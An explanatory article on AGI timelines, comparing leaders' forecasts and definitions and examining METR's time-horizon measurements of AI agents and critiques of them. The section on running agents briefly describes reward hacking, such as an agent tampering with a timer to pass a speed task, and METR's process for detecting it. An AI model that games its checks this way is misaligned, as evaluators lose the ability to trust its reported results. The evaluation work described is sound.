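# Whether AGI could arrive by 2026: the case from AI agents' time horizons and the case for later dates

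## What was predicted for 2026, and what AGI was taken to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do almost all the cognitive work that people can do. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does only one kind of task. Between 2024 and 2026 several leaders of AI companies forecast that AGI, or something close to it, could exist by the end of 2026. Other forecasters put it in the 2030s or several decades away.

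How accurate the early forecasts were depends on what counts as AGI, and people in the field use the term for quite different things. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that it was too early for such declarations (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

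Huang had offered a modest definition of AGI earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* recounts that he had in mind an AI that creates a viral app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such AIs building a company like Nvidia at zero.

### The forecasts and their wording

The 2026 date appears in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei wrote of "powerful AI" because he found the term AGI imprecise and loaded with hype. He thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He then set timing aside, since the essay is about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

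Amodei's company, Anthropic, repeated the date in firmer terms. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, it published a statement that gave the timing as "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". On 6 March, it responded to a White House request for advice on a national AI plan. In that filing, Anthropic (2025) anticipated that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, however, the company wrote that it expected that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited the forecast to Amodei's essay, although Amodei had offered 2026 only as an early possibility.

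The wording affects whether the forecast can be proved wrong. "Could emerge as soon as" gives only the earliest date in a range, with no probability, so the forecast would not be contradicted however late powerful AI arrived. "Will emerge" would be false if powerful AI did not appear in the few months around the start of 2027. The filed document does make one less-quoted prediction without a hedge, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in late January 2029.

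In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, a moderator asked Amodei whether he stood by his prediction of 2026 or 2027. According to the forum's transcript, he answered that the date would not turn out to be "that far off". He could easily see it taking a few years but found it very hard to see it taking longer. In a second essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he gave one to two years as the short end and again allowed that powerful AI could be considerably further out.

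Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, spoke at the same meeting on 22 January (PPC Land, *Musk predicts AI will surpass all humanity by 2030 in Davos talk*). According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and no later than the year after. He thought AI would be smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. He did not use the term AGI for AI smarter than any human, and did not explain how one would tell that a system had reached that level. In April 2024 he had expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, a year before the end-of-2026 date he gave at Davos, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*.

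### What each definition requires

Amodei defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use everything available to a person working at a computer, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, more skillfully than the most capable people. It autonomously completes tasks that last hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Developers can run millions of copies of it, working separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

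Anthropic's 2025 advice to the White House lists fewer properties than the 2024 essay and sets a somewhat lower standard, so a system could meet it without meeting the essay's. The system need only match Nobel Prize winners, and the numbered list omits the millions of copies and the extra speed.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind with Legg, sets a higher standard. In his interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he said AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". It would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or a new genre of art, rather than only solve hard problems that someone else has posed. He also included the physical intelligence that athletes have, and estimated that such a system was five to ten years away. When Kantrowitz suggested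 that many people would call it superintelligent, Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have done each of these things and he reserves the word superintelligence for abilities that no human brain has.

Legg describes levels of AGI on a scale. He discussed how AGI might arrive on Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), released on 11 December, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises his scheme. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI also covers exceptional achievements, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. He proposed a two-stage test for minimal AGI. The system must first pass a broad set of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people then spend months searching for a weak point, with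 access to every detail of the system. If they find none, the system counts as minimal AGI.

In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected to a similar wording from Legg. He argued that typical human performance is a lower bar than the one he and Legg had publicly discussed a year before. *A Definition of AGI*, a paper by researchers from many universities and institutes, sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is between Legg's minimal and full versions.

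Some forecasters prefer to define the milestone by jobs, asking when AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs that people can now do entirely from a computer at home. This definition doesn't depend on robots or on how quickly employers adopt new tools, because it concerns only whether the jobs could be automated. Readers of *AI Timelines*, a discussion of this question on the online forum LessWrong, had to remind one another of this distinction. One reader argued that a system able to replace these jobs would have to complete software projects that take a skilled person a week.

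| Definition | What the system must do | Expert level | Physical ability | Weeks of independent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei, Anthropic) | Equal or beat Nobel Prize winners in most fields, working through a computer | Yes | No body, but must control equipment remotely | Yes |
| AGI (Hassabis) | Everything the human mind can do, including inventing new theories and art forms | Yes, the highest | Yes | Implied: he asks for planning over years |
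| Minimal AGI (Legg) | The cognitive tasks that most people typically do | No | No | Not specified |
| Automation of remote work | 99% of current fully remote jobs | Yes, in the jobs that need it | No | Implied by the longer projects |

These definitions can't be simply ranked by difficulty. A system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields could still fail Legg's test for minimal AGI, which looks like the easiest to meet because it requires no expertise. The system would fail if the searchers found one everyday task it could not do. Researchers call such uneven ability "jagged", and it is why the same model can look like AGI to one observer and not to another.

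### Models, agents and training

In AI, a model is a large neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training, which for a language model begins with predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. An agent is a model that acts in steps. It chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action, and this repeats until the task is finished. The main quantitative case for early AGI rests on the length of the tasks that agents can finish, which researchers call the time horizon.

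Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. A benchmark score depends on both the model and the software around it. One example is GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents have to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. The AGI Society reports that the model scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

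Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers increase it by using more chips, better chips or longer training runs. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", the observation that models improve predictably as compute and training tasks grow. Much of the confidence in early dates for AGI comes from this pattern, because it lets forecasters assume that more spending will bring more progress.

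Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a second kind of training, has become important since about 2024. Developers collect tasks whose results a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests or a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training adjusts it so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. No person has to grade the work, so the process can run millions of times. The method favours work whose results are easy to check. In a Davos panel transcribed by the World Economic Forum, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their output can be verified. Checking a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment.

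### Two camps in 2023

A forecast of when AGI will arrive, or "timeline", is best stated as a spread of probabilities over dates. Someone might give a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, here 2035. It is not the year in which this person expects AGI to arrive, and if 2027 passed without AGI, that would hardly count against the forecast. Hassabis reaffirmed at Davos that he sees a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, which amounts to a median of about 2030.

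In 2023 three forecasters compared their predictions in *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation that Oliver Habryka hosted on LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Their median estimates for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063.

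Kokotajlo and Cotra both estimated how much training compute AGI would take and when developers would have that much, and they treated better methods as reducing the amount required. An old disagreement between them was over how much AI would need to train on tasks with slow feedback. A person balancing a broom learns of a mistake within a second, while a person running a company may wait months or years. If AI has to train mainly on slow tasks, the compute required rises enormously. Kokotajlo thought it would need relatively few of them. He guessed that 100 million examples of tasks lasting a million seconds (about twelve days), or even fewer, would probably be enough for every 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment.

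By 2023 Cotra largely agreed with Kokotajlo on this, but she still saw reasons to expect delays. Models were bad at learning new skills from a few examples, and they failed on unusual inputs. The kind of useful products she had pictured for 2021 had also arrived only in 2023. Kokotajlo admitted that he too had underestimated the tedious work of making systems useful, though he thought it would add a few years at most.

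Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about whether AI would transform the world before easy growth in compute ran out. For a few years companies could get more compute just by spending more, but after that the chip industry itself would have to expand. Kokotajlo thought the transformation would more likely than not come before that point, while Cotra thought it would more likely come after.

Erdil objected to the method. He gave a 50% chance that a compute-based model captured all or most of what mattered, and said that if he accepted it fully, his forecast for remote work would roughly match Cotra's. But if the model was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he fell back on the long delays usual for a technology that nobody has a concrete plan to build. He did not claim to know what was missing, but he took GPT-4's trouble with tic-tac-toe, a game whose full solution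 was probably in its training data, as a sign that such models had weaknesses nobody understood well.

Kokotajlo thought this kind of caution was misplaced when a trend can already be measured. He argued that nobody forecasting the power of computer chips halves the slope of its steady growth just because projects tend to run late. Cotra answered that a four-year forecast leaves little room for error, because doubt about almost any step pushes the date later and hardly anything pushes it earlier. Asked why the same was not true of a twenty-year forecast, she replied that big, difficult changes across a whole society are far more common over twenty years than over four.

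Kokotajlo and Erdil later looked for a test that would distinguish their views. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He said AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of them for him, in place of human engineers, within four years. Erdil said this would probably not happen within fifteen.

In later comments under *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo kept his median of 2027, while Cotra's timeline had become much shorter. Agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take a person a few hours. But she had expected to see an assistant good enough to book her flights and do simple shopping first, and none had appeared. She wrote that if she had seen both the faster progress and such an assistant, her timeline would have matched Kokotajlo's.

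## How researchers measure the length of task an AI agent can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can finish. Its researchers introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which compared a dozen leading models released since 2019. They wanted one scale for very weak and very strong models. An ordinary benchmark can't provide that for long, because a test hard enough for the newest model is far too hard for models from a few years earlier, and the next generation soon gets nearly everything right.

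An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, however long the agent takes. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is always shorter because agents succeed more often on shorter tasks.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven difficult problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 are single steps in a software developer's work that take a person from 1 to 30 seconds. The team wrote these short tasks so that it could also measure models from before 2023.

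| Time a person needs | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, a small program of system commands |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
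| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by writing special code for graphics chips |

Each task has clear instructions and does not depend on other work, and a program scores the result. Reinforcement learning is best suited to verifiable tasks like these.

METR measured how long the tasks take humans by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they could. The professionals generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. Most had attended a university ranked in the world's top 100, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates instead.

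METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, it is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. A single very slow attempt therefore raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The geometric mean also fits the rest of the method, which uses logarithms of time, because it is the same as averaging the logarithms and converting the result back.

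Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If half of the professionals failed a task, its measured length may well understate its difficulty. In an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that accounting for the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

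### Running the agents and checking for cheating

METR turns each model into an agent by adding a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's actions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group keeps its current figures, staff first try the agent on a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold that suits the model and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the agent on a separate, larger set, with six independent runs for each task, compared with about eight in the 2025 paper. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process.

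After the runs, staff look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and people look for more by hand. Several reviewers then read the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. They also check that the limit on text did not cut the agent off too early.

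The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't evaluate every model. As of its May 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. METR warns against treating its figures as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR then counts each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For the others, METR sets a passing score that represents human performance. On HCAST, this is the target the professionals were trying to reach, and on RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

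### From successes and failures to a time horizon

METR now has, for each agent, a list of tasks with their human times and the agent's successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Researchers fit h and b to the agent's results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 50%. Because the logarithms are base 2, every doubling of task length counts as one step, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

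METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve.

For the formula to give 80% at 27 minutes, the exponential term must equal 0.25, since 1/(1 + 0.25) is 0.8. So b(log2 289 − log2 27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The two logarithms differ by 3.42, so b is about 0.41.

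For a one-hour task, log2 289 − log2 60 is 2.27. Multiplying by 0.41 gives 0.93, which the formula converts to a success rate of about 72%. For an eight-hour task, which takes a person a full working day, the difference is −0.73 and the success rate is about 43%. The agent's success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, rather than dropping from 100% to zero at its horizon of nearly five hours.

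The same calculation shows differences between models that the 50% horizon alone doesn't show. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes when METR first measured it (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). Its b is about 0.56, so its curve is steeper than Opus 4.5's. Its calculated success rate is 66% on one-hour tasks, not far below Opus 4.5's, but only 26% on eight-hour tasks. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long, but almost all of its advantage was on long tasks, and the two models' 80% horizons were nearly the same.

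In the fit, METR gives less weight to tasks that are closely related, such as several versions of the same puzzle, so that large families of tasks don't dominate the result. A task in a family of nine has a third of the weight of a task on its own. The result also depends on the formula's assumption that difficulty for the agent rises by the same amount each time the time a human needs doubles. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that this is roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises.

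### From time horizons to a doubling time

To find the trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line by ordinary linear regression. A straight line on such a plot means the horizon grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor over equal periods of time. The slope gives the doubling time. If the base-2 logarithm rises by one in 207 days, the horizon doubles every 207 days.

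On METR's current task suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has one of 320 minutes. The later horizon is 5.3 times as long, which is about 2.4 doublings, or one roughly every 113 days. The regression estimates the doubling time from all the leading models at once, so the result depends less on any one of them.

The researchers estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They randomly sampled task families from their data, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, allowing repeats at each step. They did this 10,000 times and recalculated their estimates from each sample. The spread of those estimates gives the confidence interval, which was 166 to 240 days for the 207-day doubling time.

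Kwa and colleagues trust the doubling time more than the horizon of any single model. Tasks that take people equally long can differ a great deal in how hard they are for an agent. If the suite contains many easy ones, every model's horizon comes out too high. This moves the whole trend line up, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, stays about the same.

METR also tried fitting other curves to the trend. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would approach infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because the group has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve also looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

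### Results from 2025 and the new suite of January 2026

In the first published results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon, at about 50 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about 2 seconds. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

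There were already signs of faster growth. Among models from 2024 alone, the horizon doubled every 143 days. The team also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, and found a doubling time of about 70 days. The team suspected that much of this difference came from the benchmark's human completion times, which are estimates for engineers who have already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took longer than those estimates, especially on the easiest tasks. Times that are too short for easy tasks make older models look weaker than they were, and so make progress look faster.

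In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, removing 15 tasks, adding 73 and changing 53 others, which brought the total to 228. It also switched to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running AI evaluations, though this had little effect on the results. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates, so the part of the scale that matters most for the newest models was based mainly on judgement.

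| Model | 50% horizon in minutes, first suite (interval) | 50% horizon in minutes, January 2026 suite (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 (38–132) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
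| Grok 4 | 109 (48–235) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 (56–215) | – |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (59–252) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The added long tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Its upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, but the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

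The models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. A moderate change in the task list was therefore enough to shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The treatment of human times seems to affect the trend much less. ErnestScribbler varied it in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

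### The ceiling of the task suite

Within weeks the new suite was also too easy. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. That was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

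The interval is so wide because there were few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually failed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and to locate it METR needs tasks on both sides, including plenty that the agent usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to a METR researcher in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. With so few failures, a curve that crosses 50% at 10 hours can fit the results about as well as one that crosses at 50 hours.

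The same researcher thought that agents' true ability on some kinds of work was already well beyond the measured horizon. Agents had written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a chip can run. Such projects would take a person working alone many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a 12-hour horizon would suggest. The projects' very precise specifications may partly explain this.

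METR acknowledged in its *february 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original measurements had taken contractors eight hours or less, and that it would have to build much longer ones. Before it had done so, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added to METR's page on 8 May 2026, reached the top of the scale. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gave the model's horizon as roughly 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR posted a notice with the result that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The figure is best read as "16 hours or more", because a model with twice the ability might have received much the same score.

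### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended, so that they could measure longer time horizons.

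The lengths of these new tasks are estimates, because timing people on them would be very expensive. For three people to finish a task that takes one working month, about 167 hours, METR would have to pay for about 500 hours of work, a fifth of all the human time that went into the original 170 tasks. It would also have to pay for failed attempts. But any error in the estimates carries over to the horizons. If people would need only half as long as METR thinks for the longest tasks, the measured horizons of the strongest models would be up to twice as high as they should be, while the error would hardly affect those of older models.

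The update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, versus a little over threefold at the seven-month rate in the 2025 paper. The new figure falls between METR's two January figures, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so it is more consistent with the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 continuing than with a further acceleration. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months, which matches the January figure for models since 2023 rather than the original seven months.

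The exponential growth in time horizons is clearest on tasks whose answers a program can check. The models did worse on METR's new tests of judgement than on coding. Kinniment and colleagues think the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A horizon of two hours describes how hard a task is for a person. METR rejects the common reading that an agent can work on its own for two hours. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

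An agent with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than an even chance on each. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest, so retrying would help only with those tasks.

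The horizon also applies only to the kinds of work in the suite, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR later studied other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so the same agent might manage days of one kind of work but only minutes of another.

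Even for software tasks, METR's human times are those of people new to the project. METR compares its contractors to a new hire or a freelancer, who must first learn how everything works. When Kwa and colleagues tested contractors on some of METR's own programming jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The agents' success rates on these jobs fit the contractors' times better than the staff's. A task rated at eight hours on METR's scale might therefore take an employee who knows the code about half an hour to an hour and a half.

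For these reasons, METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job with an eight-hour working day. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and produce results that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on such "messier" tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

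A long task must also be a single piece of work. METR has in mind something like repairing a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people or copies of a model could solve them at the same time.

Many employers would want much higher reliability than the 50% and 80% used for the published horizons. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to be growing in much the same way, from a much lower starting point.

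## How much weight the time-horizon figures can bear

Critics dispute both the level of METR's time horizons, such as the 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview, and their rate of growth. An error that affects all tasks equally distorts only the level, but one that is larger for long tasks also distorts the growth rate, because newer models' horizons depend mostly on those tasks.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

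METR's formula assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions:

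log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × d

P is the chance of success, a is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and b sets how sharply P falls as d rises. Human time enters only at the next step, where Nguyen and Fithian describe difficulty as a curve that depends on the logarithm of human time, plus random amounts for the task and its family. The curve is a monotone spline, a smooth line made of joined pieces that can bend but never turn downwards. METR's formula in effect uses a straight line instead.

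The fitted curve is nearly straight over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is therefore only slightly harder for a model than a 3-minute one, but a five-hour task, which is also a tenfold increase in length, is much harder than a 30-minute one. This means that the same multiple on METR's chart can represent different gains in ability.

To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the models' success on them. The spline did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction changes past figures more than current ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they converted their ability estimates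 to minutes, the trend was almost identical to METR's.

No task in the January 2026 suite takes more than 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond that. If there is another flat stretch, horizons could increase sharply after a small gain in ability. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 extend into this range.

### Noise in the human times

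METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although it may come from one or two people's times or from an estimate. When ErnestScribbler accounted for this uncertainty, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14%, because random errors on many tasks largely cancel out. A systematic error would not cancel out. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, all horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 hours or 37.

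The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people on the harder tasks. If so, their fast times would make hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than measured.

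In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published in March 2026, Alexander Barry estimates that about 80% of individual times fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. For tasks whose length METR only estimated, the factor is 4. The estimates can even put tasks in the wrong order. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* mentions a task whose easy version METR lists at 18 hours and whose hard version it lists at 10 hours.

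Noise of this kind probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest listed times tend to have times that are too high. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the task times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. Barry considers the correction very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for the leading models. The horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, so noise may have made the most recent growth look faster than it was.

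### Who the testers were

In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin objects to how METR obtained the times. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin calculated that it had about three successful attempts per HCAST task, many of them by the same people. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few people, all from one social network, to software engineers as a whole.

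He also finds it bizarre that METR paid people by the hour in a study of how long they take. The testers earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they made more by working slowly. METR also offered bonuses for success and for being the fastest, which gave them a reason to work faster, so the net effect on the times is unclear.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's 2025 paper, answered several common criticisms in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, published by METR in January 2026. Kwa agrees that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the testers. Using a different reasonable convention for the human times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, but he thinks applying one convention consistently matters most. METR also accepts that its times probably overstate what an expert would need in an ordinary job, since its testers start without knowing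 the project.

Witkin's criticism therefore seriously weakens claims such as "this model can do five hours of an engineer's work". It weakens estimates of the growth rate less, because a small and unrepresentative group can still provide a consistent measure if its bias is about the same on short and long tasks.

Witkin also complains that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Barry checked part of this by removing the public tasks, which include 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the January suite and all five from RE-Bench. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change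 one model's figure.

METR found similar growth in other fields, which suggests that the trend is not specific to one set of tasks, although Kwa puts horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin replied that the other benchmarks don't count as independent evidence, because many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts blog article about the original 2025 results, adds that progress may be slower in some kinds of work, just as wind turbine prices have fallen more slowly than solar panel prices.

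### The choice of 50%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, says METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate reliably. METR's curve is steepest at 50%, so an error of one percentage point in the success rate barely changes the estimated horizon there. At 99% the curve is almost level, and the same error shifts the estimate about 25 times as far, measured in doublings.

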